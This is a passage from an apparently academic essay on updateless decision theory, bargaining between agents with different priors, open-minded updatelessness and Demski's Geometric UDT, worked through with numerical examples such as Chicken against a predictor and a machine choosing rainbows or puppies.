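The cake policy looks less attractive to anyone who has only one probability for red. If that probability is p, Alice expects 30p from the policy and Bob expects 30(1 − p). These add up to 30 whatever p is, compared with 40 for the even split. The objection also holds without adding their utilities together, because Alice gains from the bet only if p is above 2/3 and Bob gains only if p is below 1/3. No single probability makes both of them better off, so they agree to the policy only because they disagree about how likely red is.

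Mongin calls this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity" in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997). He imagines a poor country with old crafts and a gentle way of life, next to a richer country that is modernising fast. An international organisation offers to pay for a bridge between them. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to bring in many foreign goods and techniques that will sweep away the old way of life. The rest want it because they expect only a little extra trade, which will make life more convenient and leave the traditions they love intact. Mongin holds that their unanimity gives the organisation no reason to build the bridge.

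Mongin argues that an outside observer needs reasons for preferring one option to another and must take them from the people concerned, whose bare preferences aren't reasons. When people want the same thing for conflicting reasons, the observer has no way to choose between those reasons, and so doesn't have to follow their agreement. Mongin thinks the observer's deliberation then has no definite result, not that the bridge is a bad idea.

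He also connects this to an impossibility theorem. Suppose a group's preferences, like each member's, must come from one probability function and one utility function, and must respect every unanimous preference. If the members differ enough in both beliefs and values, the group must take its probabilities or its utilities from a single member, and on a stricter reading of the unanimity requirement, no such preferences exist.

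Critch's joint policy avoids this result because it lets the value of an outcome depend on who predicted the colour, so the group doesn't have an ordinary utility function. With equal starting weights, giving Alice the whole cake counts for 13.5 if the cake is red and 1.5 if it is green, although she enjoys it just as much either way. This dependence lets the group respect every unanimous preference, including the spurious ones.

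### Telling a bet from a trade

Rejecting every agreement between people with different beliefs would rule out much useful trade. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) look for a narrower test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. They start from two trades with the same mathematical form. In the first, one person values an apple twice as much as a banana, another has the opposite tastes, and they swap fruit. In the second, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks there is a one-third chance, and they each bet a dollar on it. All four people expect to gain, but the bet depends on beliefs about the oil price that can't both be right, while the swap depends only on tastes, which can't be wrong.

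In the third example, a computer scientist gives her start-up a 90% chance of making $10 million, but doesn't want to risk the $1 million it needs. An investor puts up the money in return for half the profit. He gives the company only a 30% chance, but the deal is still worth 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million to him. They disagree about the odds, but both would want the deal under either her belief or his.

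Under this test, an agreement counts as an improvement if everyone it affects prefers it by their own beliefs, and if there is also some single belief, which nobody has to hold, under which they would all prefer it. The start-up deal meets both conditions, but the bet on oil does not.

One can apply the second half of the test without knowing what the parties believe. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a suitable shared belief exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the parties, the weighted average of their utilities goes up in at least one possible state of the world. In the cake example, equal weights show that the move from the split to the bet fails, because the average is 20 under the split and 15 under the bet, whether the cake is red or green. Other economists have proposed stricter tests, such as requiring that everyone gain according to everyone's beliefs, and the bet fails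 those too.

In the joint mugging, Alice's promise to refund Bob's $100 passes, because both would want it if they agreed that tails had a probability above 1/6. The sale of Bob's prize fails because it only moves money between them, so under any shared belief one person's expected gain is the other's expected loss. Agents with different priors can therefore sometimes find a joint policy that is more than a bet, even when one of them would otherwise refuse to take part.

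But the test doesn't count splitting the cake as an improvement on the bet either, because Alice and Bob both still prefer the bet. Since fewer moves count as improvements, the parties have more optimal policies to choose between. Gilboa and Samuelson have since argued, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, that the test may also be too narrow for people who aren't Bayesian, such as those who face ambiguity.

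The objection relies on the difference between a belief and a taste. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that this difference would disappear if probabilities were only part of a convenient way to describe people's choices. They reject that view for economics, where people often argue about what each other's probabilities should be. The view is harder to reject for an updateless agent's prior, which the agent keeps using to judge policies whatever it observes. Alice's choices alone don't reveal whether her prior is a belief or a measure of how much she cares about each possible world. If it measures how much she cares, her deal with Bob is like the swap of fruit, and neither of them need be mistaken. If it is a belief about the cake, the objection applies, but it is mainly a reason for an outsider not to endorse the deal, because by Alice's own prior Bob is wrong and she should take the bet.

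### What Alice and Bob still have to settle

The theorem describes all the Pareto optimal policies but does not determine which one to adopt. As Critch points out, maximising one party's utility and ignoring the other is Pareto optimal, and no one would expect two countries to agree to it. The table shows how the policy for the cake depends on Alice's starting weight.

| Alice's starting weight | Red cake | Green cake | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob |
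|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/19 (5%) | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 1/19 to 2/11 (18%) | Split | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 (82%) | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 9/11 to 18/19 (95%) | All to Alice | Split | 29 | 18 |
| Above 18/19 | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

At the boundaries, the rule allows either of the neighbouring policies or a lottery between them, so the weights don't always determine what each person gets.

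A disagreement point, which is what each party gets without a deal, narrows the choice. If Alice could get half a cake without Bob's help, she would reject the policies worth 0 or 18 to her. The Nash bargaining solution selects the single outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement point. If neither gets any cake without a deal, it selects the bet worth 27 to each. If Alice could secure 25 on her own and Bob nothing, it selects the policy that gives her all of a red cake and half of a green one, because the product of their gains is 4 × 18 = 72, compared with 2 × 27 = 54 for the even bet. Critch's theorem doesn't use a disagreement point, and he warns that Alice may exaggerate hers to get a larger weight.

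Alice may also lie about her beliefs. Suppose the robot starts with equal weights and relies on the beliefs that Alice and Bob report. If Alice says she gives red only a 50% probability, she still has five times Bob's weight after a red cake, so she gets all of it. But after a green cake she now has more than half of Bob's weight, so the robot splits it. Given her real beliefs, she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27, while Bob's expectation falls to 18. If Bob tells the same lie, the robot sees no disagreement and always splits the cake, which gives them 20 each. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means reporting one's prior truthfully.

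Critch also assumes that the parties' beliefs are common knowledge and that neither party wants to revise them further. An example from Mongin shows how much this matters. An urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, put it back, and tell an observer, but not each other, whether they think the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Both say odd. The observer can infer that each drew a white ball, so the total is two, which is even. If they had heard each other's answers, they would have changed their minds too.

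Alice should therefore ask why Bob expects a green cake. If he has seen something she hasn't, she may want to revise her own belief before she bets against his. Critch suggests that she might give up some weight in exchange for his information, but leaves the design of such an exchange as an open problem.

An updateless Alice would instead evaluate a policy of betting with anyone who turns out to believe what Bob believes. The bet is worthwhile only if her prior gives a red cake a probability above two thirds in the cases where she meets such a person. That probability may be well below 90% if her prior treats other people's opinions as good evidence. Alice and Bob can profit from their disagreement only if each still favors the bet after making this calculation.

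### Bargaining without contact

So far, Alice and Bob have been able to talk, or at least to share a robot. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies agents that can't affect each other because they live too far apart in a very large universe. If such agents reason alike, they can cooperate through superrationality, since an agent that makes some effort on behalf of the others' values has evidence that they do the same for it. But they have to arrive at the same compromise without communicating.

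In Treutlein's model, each agent has a type, which describes its values and circumstances. The agents share a prior, so their beliefs about who else exists differ only because each has updated on its own type. Treutlein calls this common prior assumption unrealistic, at least for humans, and is unsure how far the cooperation would break down without it.

Treutlein considers a simpler version in which everyone knows who the others are and what they want, and proves that the agents must in general all maximise the same weighted sum of utilities to reach a Pareto optimal outcome. Suppose Alice can currently give Bob 2 units of utility for each unit she gives up, and Bob can give her 1 unit for each unit he gives up. If she gives up 1 and he gives up 1.5, both end up half a unit better off. Such gains remain whenever the two are trading off their utilities at different rates.

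The agents could try to find the weights by putting everyone's utilities on a common scale, for example by giving them all the same variance. Treutlein objects that this can leave someone worse off than with no compromise. In one example with two agents, the method selects an outcome in which one gains 3 and the other loses 1. The objection also applies to updateless agents, because an updateless agent won't join a compromise that its own prior tells it to expect a loss from.

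Treutlein therefore prefers the Nash bargaining solution. It follows from a few plausible axioms and economists already know it well, so agents who can't communicate might each settle on it. With several types, the solution maximizes the product of the types' gains, each raised to the power of that type's prior probability. An advantage of this weighting is that describing a single type as two identical ones doesn't change the result. But the weighting also makes the solution depend on a common prior. If Alice thought her own type made up half of all agents and Bob thought it made up a tenth, they would use different powers and could choose different compromises.

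The disagreement point is hard to choose here too. The obvious candidate is the outcome in which each agent pursues only its own values, but another is the outcome in which each has chosen the threat that most improves its bargaining position. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players get 3 each if they don't cooperate, but one of them can make the other lose 6 while losing only 1 itself. When the players bargain from their threats, the threatened player ends up with 2.5, less than the 3 it would have got without bargaining. Treutlein doubts that threats should count between agents who never make any, but leaves the question open.

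With three agents, even the peaceful starting point may not be stable. In another example, the first two agents get 5 each and the third gets 15 if all three pursue their own values. But the first two also share a goal, and if they both switch to it, they get 8 each and the third gets only 5. No agreement can give the first two at least 8 each and still give the third 15.

Treating one's own choice as evidence also doesn't determine the compromise. Suppose each agent believes that if it picks the Nash bargaining solution, the others will too, and that otherwise they will pursue their own values. Then each agent does best by picking it, so they all do, which confirms the belief. Treutlein proves that the same is true of any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as no cooperation, so the agents still have to choose among many equilibria.

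How much each type stands to gain from a compromise depends on how likely it considers the other type. Treutlein calculates the gain for two equally common types with limited resources. If utility grows with the square root of resources, and each agent thinks any other agent is equally likely to be of either type, both types expect 41% more from the compromise than from acting alone. If each thinks the other type makes up only a quarter of the other agents, the gain falls to about 5%, and at a tenth it is below 1%. If utility instead grows with the logarithm of resources, the gain falls more slowly, and the figures for a billion units of resources are 93%, 30% and 9%. These calculations all use the common prior. Treutlein lists as an open problem how agents without one could estimate the others' gains.

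## The case for changing the prior by which policies are judged

Critch's joint policy is a bargain between Alice and Bob that leaves their differing priors unchanged. Two other proposals let an updateless agent replace its original prior. Both are meant for a single agent whose original prior may have been poor. But an agent that can replace its prior might also end up judging policies by the same standard as someone else, so we should check whether each proposal would have that effect.

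### Possibilities the prior left out

A prior can be poor because it leaves out a possibility. Someone learning a board game may not know one of the rules, and so may give no probability to the moves it allows. Philosophers call the later discovery of such a possibility "awareness growth". Ordinary Bayesian updating can't deal with it, because an agent that is certain that either X or Y is true will stay certain of this whatever it observes. If the agent later thinks of a third possibility, Z, it has no probability left to give to Z.

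An updateless agent that commits early is especially likely to have missed something. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin distinguish two ways the agent could respond when it discovers what it missed. A closed-minded agent sticks to its old plan. This keeps it consistent over time, but the plan may now be a bad one or call for a move that a newly discovered rule forbids.

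An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at "time 0", when it became updateless, over all the possibilities it now knows about. It then follows the policy that looks best by that prior, among the policies that fit what it has already done. One reader said, roughly, that an agent following this approach can't really bind its future self, but it can do what it would have bound itself to do, given the prior it now reconstructs.

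### Chicken against a crazy predictor

Macé and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game of Chicken in which Alice's opponent is a predictor. The predictor knows Alice's policy and moves first, making the best reply to that policy. Alice sees its move before she makes her own. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and it dares, and −10 if they crash.

If Alice's policy is to swerve when she sees the predictor dare, the predictor will dare, and she gets −1. If her policy is to dare regardless, the predictor will swerve, and she gets 0, so daring regardless is her best policy.

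Now suppose there is a probability p that the predictor is "crazy", meaning that it dares regardless of Alice's policy. Never giving way leads to a crash with probability p and gives a payoff of 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is −10p. Giving way has a payoff of −1, because both types of predictor dare against it. Alice should therefore give way if p is above 1/10. A rational predictor could be crazy in this sense because it has unusual preferences, or because it has committed itself on some principle of fairness that Alice has never thought of.

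Suppose Alice hasn't considered that a predictor might be crazy. She adopts the policy of never giving way and fully expects the predictor to swerve. When it dares instead, she realizes that it might be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she dares anyway, but if she is open-minded, she first works out what p should have been. If she thinks she should have given each type the same probability, p is 1/2, never giving way is worth −5, and she swerves. Macé and colleagues call this equal split unrealistic and suggest she might do better to think about how evolution could have shaped her opponents.

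An open-minded Alice still differs from one who updates. After seeing the predictor dare, an updating Alice compares −1 with −10 and always swerves. An open-minded Alice who decides that p should have been 5% compares −1 with −0.5 and drives straight. She does so even though she is sure to crash, since only a crazy predictor would dare against that policy.

### How a normal predictor exploits her

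A normal predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. If it swerves, she never thinks of the crazy type, and she dares. If it dares, she thinks of the crazy type, raises p to 1/2 and swerves. So the predictor dares, and Alice gets −1. The predictor would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

Alice could guard against this by keeping her old policy whenever changing it would let someone exploit her, as in the second version of open-mindedness that Macé and colleagues define. Under that version, she never gives way in this game, and normal predictors then swerve. But when p is 1/2, she follows a policy she values at −5, although she could have one worth −1.

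Alice therefore can't always be both ex ante optimal by her revised prior and safe from exploitation. Macé and colleagues choose optimality. The −1 already includes what she loses to normal predictors. If she accepts her revised prior, she should think that loss is worth bearing to avoid crashing into crazy predictors.

In the discussion under *Open-minded updatelessness*, one reader objected that in ordinary Chicken, a player who has any way of revoking a commitment loses value, because a normal opponent will dare against someone who hasn't firmly committed. The reply was that Alice loses value against some opponents, but not in expectation if she judges by the prior she should have had.

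A more serious objection, from the writer who first posted about commitment races, in which agents hurry to bind themselves before others do, was that agents can influence one another's revised priors. An opponent who acts crazy in a way Alice didn't expect can make her add the crazy type to her prior, with enough probability that she gives way. If everyone does this, the commitment race resumes. The authors replied that others can profit only by making Alice aware of things she would have wanted to know about from the start.

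This answer works if Alice's way of setting p doesn't depend on her opponents' behaviour. If she raises p every time someone does something strange, her opponents can push it above 1/10 whenever they like. The critic conceded that a reconstructed prior is probably harder to influence than ordinary beliefs, since behaviour that Alice had already considered possible wouldn't change it. But the critic doubted that this solves the whole problem.

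An open-minded agent may decide to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues give three possible reasons: a fixed policy may take less computation, the agent may fear that new ideas will lead it to beliefs or preferences it now rejects, and others may treat a closed-minded agent differently, for example because a fixed policy may be easier to simulate and therefore a more effective commitment.

### Do open-minded agents end up with the same prior?

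Open-mindedness can sometimes remove a disagreement that evidence can't. In the joint counterfactual mugging, Bob refused to pay because his prior probability of tails was 5%, below the break-even point of 1/11.

Suppose he did so because he had only ever thought of coins weighted towards heads. He then learns that fair coins exist, and decides that he should have given them a prior probability of w. His revised probability of tails is 0.05(1 − w) + 0.5w, which is above 1/11 exactly when w is above 1/11. If w is at least 10%, he now agrees with Alice that they should both pay. He can make this change after seeing the coin land heads, because he is still ignoring the result of the toss.

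But two agents can be aware of all the same possibilities and give them different probabilities. If Alice splits her prior equally between normal and crazy predictors, she gives way, whereas Bob doesn't if he thinks evolution rarely produces crazy ones and sets p at 5%. Equal splitting is also unstable, because p depends on how many types Alice distinguishes. If she learns to distinguish crazy predictors with odd preferences from those with odd principles, she has three types to split between, and p rises to 2/3.

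Macé and colleagues assume some method of setting priors without specifying it, and they note that an agent might also revise the method as it reflects. One popular idea, reverse Bayesianism, is that the ratios between the old probabilities should stay the same. If Alice thought X three times as likely as Y, she should still think so after she thinks of Z. But the rule doesn't determine the probability of Z, which is exactly what Alice and Bob disagree about. Probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% for X, Y and Z would satisfy it, and so would 3%, 1% and 96%. Critics also object that thinking of Z may be a good reason to change one's mind about X and Y.

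*How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* (2022) examines whether the usual arguments for Bayesian updating can supply a better rule. These arguments all support the same rule for new evidence, but they support several rules for new awareness, some too weak and others too strong. The paper concludes that rationality constrains our response to awareness growth much less than our response to evidence.

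In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that orthodox Bayesianism can handle awareness growth well without a new theory, and rejects a common argument to the contrary based on "catchall" propositions. A catchall is a hypothesis such as "everything I have thought of so far is wrong". Macé and colleagues, answering a reader, agreed that Alice should include one in her prior and that it might stop her from making a rash commitment. Once she had a specific hypothesis to replace the catchall, she would still have to decide whether to judge her policy by the old prior or a new one.

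The term "open-minded" comes from a proposal by Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn for adding new hypotheses to a statistical analysis as it goes along. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that the proposal loses the usual Bayesian guarantee of converging on the true hypothesis, and offer a version that keeps a form of it. Such a guarantee is less reassuring for Alice and Bob because, as updateless agents, they don't judge policies by their latest beliefs, even when those beliefs have converged.

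### Lizard World

Open-mindedness repairs a prior that is too narrow, but Demski is more worried about priors that are too broad. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024, also headed *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*), he imagines an agent whose prior gives it a 50% chance of finding itself in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake and give a large reward to any agent whose policy matches an updating agent's.

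On Earth, the agent meets Omega and must decide whether to pay $100 in a counterfactual mugging. A policy of paying is worth $450 if the agent is on Earth, but it forfeits the lizards' reward if the agent is in Lizard World. If the prior gives the two worlds equal odds, the agent should refuse to pay when the reward is worth more than $450. If the prior gives Lizard World only one chance in a million, the agent should still refuse when the reward is worth more than about $450 million.

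Being sure it is on Earth doesn't help the agent, because it still gives the lizards the weight they had in its prior. Worlds that punish updating could cancel out the lizards, though it would be surprising if a broad prior balanced the two exactly.

People who say that UDT pays Omega assume that nothing else in the prior interferes. Demski thinks this is a large assumption. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, and a broad prior contains many strange worlds.

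Demski also asks how long an updateless agent should keep paying for the same coin toss. Suppose the coin lands heads and Omega returns every week to ask for another $100. If it had landed tails, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for each week the agent would have paid on heads. The calculation is the same every week, so UDT pays forever. Demski expects that many people would pay at first but would feel foolish by the hundredth week. He expects them to be even more uneasy if Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin.

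As a possible compromise, Demski describes a principle called Eventual Learning. At time t, the agent follows UDT but uses its beliefs from an earlier time f(t) as its prior, where f(t) grows without limit. If f(t) is t/10, for example, an agent that saw the coin land in week 1 pays Omega for nine weeks and stops in the tenth, when the result becomes part of the beliefs it uses. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, the agent could go on paying, because its older beliefs would never include the latest result. Demski offers the principle mainly to show how UDT can refuse to learn, and doesn't claim that rationality requires it.

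Eventual Learning would bring Alice and Bob to a common standard wherever ordinary updating would, but it would take longer. If Omega kept repeating their joint mugging with the same coin, both would eventually judge policies by beliefs that included the coin landing heads. They would then agree to refuse, as updating agents do immediately.

### Which prior is correct?

In Demski's essay, an imaginary opponent argues that a UDT agent sacrifices the world it is in only when it has a good reason to, and that learning would make it ignore those reasons. Demski replies that a reason according to the prior isn't necessarily a good one. The opponent answers that an agent must trust its own prior, since that is the most accurate description of reality it can give.

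To challenge this, Demski imagines people who are building a machine that follows UDT. They know exactly what humans value and want to give the machine the human prior, but have only narrowed that prior down to two candidates. One candidate is so bad that, by the other's standards, even a 50–50 mixture of the two would lead to disaster. The opponent agrees that the machine should find out which candidate is right and judge policies by that one. Demski argues that people are in the same position. They don't fully know which prior they endorse, so they should update on evidence about that, even if they remain updateless about other things.

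The opponent also warns that an agent that updates will want to turn itself into one that doesn't. In 2024 Demski could answer that nobody had proved that UDT agents wouldn't modify themselves too. That answer has since weakened. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* cites a 2025 theorem that a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers modifying itself over its best alternative.

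If there were one correct prior, Alice and Bob could both look for it. Demski writes as if a prior can be correct, but he calls this correctness "subjectively objective", meaning that it depends on the standard an agent would endorse if it thought carefully enough. Alice and Bob might each reach such a standard and still disagree.

### Values that reach into other worlds

In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski turns these ideas into a definite rule. His main example is a superintelligent machine that thinks humans are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies. It will learn which they value within three seconds of starting up, and can then fill the universe with either. A universe of rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, but a universe of puppies is worth only 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to mass-produce.

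Ordinary UDT works well if each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in its own world, because making whatever humans turn out to value has an expected value of (100 + 90)/2 = 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows. But what Demski calls a "nosy" hypothesis also assigns value to what happens in other worlds. If puppies are valuable, perhaps they would be just as valuable in a world where humans preferred rainbows.

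Values like this are hard to exclude. People can care about patterns in the Game of Life, a simple mathematical system, even if no one runs it on a computer. Mathematics also contains descriptions of both rainbow world and puppy world, and someone in one world might run a detailed simulation of the other.

The table shows what each policy is worth if both hypotheses care about the two worlds equally.

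| Policy | If humans value rainbows | If humans value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make what humans don't value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

UDT chooses the first policy, so the machine makes rainbows even after it learns that humans value puppies. This happens only if the hypotheses are very nosy. If each hypothesis gives the other world n times the weight of its own, always making rainbows is worth 50 + 50n, which is more than 95 only if n is above 0.9.

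### A bargain between hypotheses

Geometric UDT divides the prior into hypotheses and treats them as if they were parties to a negotiation. The disagreement point is what each hypothesis expects from the policy an updating agent would follow. The rule then applies the Nash bargaining solution. If π₀ is the updating agent's policy and V_h(π) is the value of policy π according to hypothesis h, the machine chooses the policy π that maximises the product, over all the hypotheses, of

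V_h(π) − V_h(π₀)

In the example, an updating machine makes whatever humans value, so the disagreement point is 100 for the rainbow hypothesis and 90 for the puppy hypothesis. Each extra universe of rainbows adds 100 by the first hypothesis and takes away 90 by the second, whichever world the machine makes it in, so any change from the matching policy that is better by one hypothesis is worse by the other. The matching policy is therefore already Pareto optimal between the hypotheses, and the rule keeps it.

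Bargaining changes the outcome when the hypotheses can both gain from a trade. Suppose the machine can make 1 rainbow or 10 puppies in rainbow world, and 10 rainbows or 1 puppy in puppy world. An updating machine makes 1 rainbow in rainbow world and 1 puppy in puppy world. If it instead makes 10 puppies in rainbow world and 10 rainbows in puppy world, each hypothesis gets 10 of what it values instead of 1, and the product of the gains is 9 × 9 = 81. Geometric UDT chooses this policy, and so does ordinary UDT at even odds.

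Any policy the rule selects is also the best policy under some prior, because it is Pareto optimal. Demski distinguishes this "fair" prior from the "honest" prior, which contains the probabilities the agent actually believes. In the first example, the honest prior gives each hypothesis 50%, while the fair prior gives the rainbow hypothesis 9/19, or about 47%. If that figure were higher, always making rainbows would beat matching, and if it were lower, always making puppies would beat matching. All four policies tie under the fair prior, so the matching policy is optimal under that prior, but not uniquely so. Like the weights in Critch's joint policy, the fair prior is used to choose a policy that is acceptable from several points of view, and the agent need not believe it.

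Judging policies by the honest prior can mean ignoring a hypothesis completely, even one that turns out to be true. The fair prior prevents this, but it can select a policy with much lower expected value by the honest prior. Suppose the machine was 99.9% sure from the start that humans value rainbows. By its honest prior, always making rainbows would then be worth 199.8, and matching only about 100. Geometric UDT still chooses matching, because an updating machine would make puppies in puppy world however unlikely that world had seemed beforehand.

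### Why not just make rainbows?

A reader of *Geometric UDT* replied that, on Demski's assumptions, always making rainbows is the right answer. If both hypotheses value the same thing in every world, it makes no difference which world the machine is in, so it should make whichever takes fewer resources.

Demski answered that this would be correct if a 50–50 mixture of rainbows and puppies were the best description of what people want. But he has in mind people who have true values and don't know what they are. For them, always making rainbows risks a catastrophe that the machine could avoid, since it will soon learn what those values are. The reader wasn't convinced, objecting that even if the 50–50 split represents uncertainty about true values, satisfying those values counts the same in every world.

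Demski admits that in his defence he looks beyond expected utility for a guarantee about people's true values, whatever those are. But the table shows that this guarantee is limited, because matching doesn't always give people more of what they truly value. If humans value rainbows, matching is worth 100 and always making rainbows is worth 200. Matching does better only if they value puppies. Still, under either hypothesis, it yields at least as much as an updating machine would, which may be a good reason to choose it.

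The rule also ranks matching and its opposite equally, because a machine that makes puppies in rainbow world and rainbows in puppy world gives the hypotheses the same 100 and 90. The rule would rank matching higher if each hypothesis gave even slightly more weight to its own world.

A related problem appears in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019), which applies Nash bargaining to a person unsure which moral theory is true. The paper considers a donor who can't decide whether to help poor people or animals and wants to split the money. In simple cases like this, the bargaining rule rates tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to one cause as highly as splitting the money, which doesn't seem to be what such donors want. In Demski's example, a fair coin that decides between rainbows everywhere and puppies everywhere is also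 worth 100 and 90, so the rule rates it as highly as matching, even though it has an even chance of producing the catastrophe he wants to avoid.

Another reader suggested changing the machine's goal so that it fits its behaviour to the values it observes around it, instead of promoting those values in every possible world. The hypotheses would then no longer be nosy, and ordinary UDT would choose to match. This is a simple solution if people's values are local. But Demski doesn't give nosy hypotheses zero probability, because human values may well be nosy.

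### Opposites and double losses

The product of gains can fail to favor a beneficial trade when one hypothesis is the negative of another. Suppose we add two hypotheses to the earlier trade, in which two hypotheses each gain 9. Tall towers are good under one of the new hypotheses and equally bad under the other. The trade doesn't affect towers, so the new hypotheses gain nothing, and the product is 9 × 9 × 0 × 0 = 0. No policy can do better, because any gain for one of the new hypotheses is a loss for the other. The rule therefore ranks the trade equal to the disagreement point, although the trade benefits two hypotheses and harms none.

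One could fix this case by leaving out any hypothesis that can't gain. But if the prior is so broad that every hypothesis has an exact opposite, any change of policy that helps one hypothesis hurts another. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning. He suggests that the policy might then only have to be Pareto optimal for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes what humans really value, but he doesn't say how to choose the coalition.

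A reader noticed another flaw, which is easier to fix. If a policy gives two hypotheses gains of −20 and −30, the product is 600, which is higher than the 81 from the trade. The rule must therefore exclude any policy that leaves a hypothesis worse off than the disagreement point, as the Nash bargaining solution normally does.

### How to divide the prior

What Geometric UDT recommends also depends on what counts as a separate hypothesis. If rainbows and puppies belong to one hypothesis with an uncertain utility function, there is nobody to bargain with, and the machine makes rainbows everywhere. Demski's partial remedy is to raise each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability before multiplying. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the same weighting, and point out that splitting a theory into two identical copies then makes no difference. (The reader who noticed the double losses also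 worried that these powers would favour unlikely hypotheses when the gains are below 1. They don't, because changing the units multiplies every policy's score by the same amount.)

The remedy doesn't help when the parts have different interests. In ordinary counterfactual mugging with a prize of $1,000, an updating agent refuses to pay. A Geometric UDT agent pays if heads and tails are parts of a single hypothesis, for an expected gain of $450. If they are separate hypotheses, paying makes the heads hypothesis $100 worse off than the disagreement point, so the agent refuses.

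In 2024 Demski had suggested a bargain between these two branches in which the agent sometimes pays. The agent starts with $500, and Omega asks for $100 up to five times in the heads branch, adding $10,000 to the other branch for each payment. If the agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two branches, it pays twice, which leaves $300 in the heads branch and $20,500 in the other. But this calculation uses a disagreement point of $0. If the branches keep their $500 when they don't agree, as they would under an updating agent's policy, the heads branch has no reason to pay even once.

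The result in Lizard World depends just as much on how the hypotheses are divided. If Earth and Lizard World are separate hypotheses, the disagreement point already gives the Lizard World hypothesis the lizards' reward, because the lizards reward the updating agent's policy. Paying Omega would take that reward away. Unless the agent can make up for the loss in some other way, it won't pay under Geometric UDT, however unlikely Lizard World is. Under ordinary UDT, it would pay if the probability were low enough. Geometric UDT does protect the agent from lizards that reward other behavior. If they rewarded it for wearing an uncomfortable hat on Earth, the Earth hypothesis could block that policy, because the updating agent wouldn't wear the hat.

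Demski returns to the rule from *Geometric UDT* in *Coherent Care*, an essay on what counts as a fair test of a decision theory. There he takes the division of the prior into hypotheses to represent an agent's moral uncertainty, or "what we might care about". If the agent has no such uncertainty, the whole prior is one hypothesis and the rule is ordinary UDT. This gives a reason to put heads and tails in the same hypothesis, since the coin has nothing to do with what the agent values.

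*Coherent Care* also says that with a fine enough division, the right behaviour is completely updateful. Under the product rule, it is only almost completely updateful. In the symmetric mugging, where Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, an agent that always pays gains $900 in each branch. Geometric UDT therefore pays even if heads and tails are separate hypotheses.

A further difficulty is how many decisions to bargain over at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give some money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in two moral theories. One puts most weight on the choice about money, and the other on the choice about killing. If the theories bargain over each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each, which has an average value of 0 under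 both theories. If they bargain over both choices together, she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which has a value of 9 under both.

An updateless agent is well placed to make the larger bargain because it chooses a whole policy at once. But no real agent can list every decision it will face, and the result depends on which ones it includes. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer maximising expected value across moral theories.

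### From one agent's hypotheses to two agents

*Coherent Care* proposes that decisions belong to a single agent when they share a purpose, and that shared moral uncertainty can represent this purpose. Different agents may have different moral uncertainty. If Alice and Bob each follow Geometric UDT, each makes a separate bargain among their own moral hypotheses. Alice's bargain includes Bob's values only if she thinks they might be hers.

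They could instead treat themselves as the two parties and apply the rule to a joint policy, each judging it by their own prior. In the joint mugging, this would settle how much Alice should pay Bob on heads to persuade him to take part. An updating agent refuses to pay Omega, so both start from $0. If she pays him s dollars on heads and they make no other trades, she expects to gain 450 − 0.5s and he expects to gain 0.95s − 45. The product of these gains is largest when s is about $474, which gives her an expected gain of about $213 and him about $405. Their priors haven't changed, so this is the joint policy of the previous section with a rule for choosing among the Pareto optimal outcomes.

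The rule gives a definite answer here because Alice and Bob both know what an updating agent would do. In Chicken they don't know, because an updating player swerves if it expects the other to dare and dares if it expects the other to swerve. Alice and Bob may therefore name different disagreement points, each favouring the one who names it. Bob may also reject an updating agent's policy as the disagreement point if he can do better by committing never to give way. The hypotheses inside one agent can't reject it in this way, because the agent decides for all of them what happens if they don't agree.

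## When should an agent fix its policy?

A commitment never to give way is most useful to Bob if he makes it before Alice does the same. In the standard account of UDT, neither can commit before the other, because both choose their policies as if they had observed nothing. But real agents need time to work out which policy is best, and what they learn while doing so can change their choice.

### Thinking as a kind of updating

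Suppose Omega runs the counterfactual mugging on the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin, with an even digit in place of heads. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives even and odd a probability of one half each, so it values a policy of paying at $450, the same as with the coin. If it calculates the digit first and gets an even number, paying looks like a pure loss. Thinking for longer changes the agent's valuation without any new observation of the world, so *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* counts thinking as a kind of updating.

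UDT handles a coin flip easily because a prior can include both a heads world and a tails world, and both are consistent. But only one value of the digit is consistent with mathematics, and a perfect reasoner would have been certain of it from the start. An ordinary reasoner is unsure only because it hasn't finished calculating, so its "prior" for the digit is whatever it believed at some earlier stage. An agent is logically updateless if it judges policies by those earlier beliefs, regardless of what it has calculated since.

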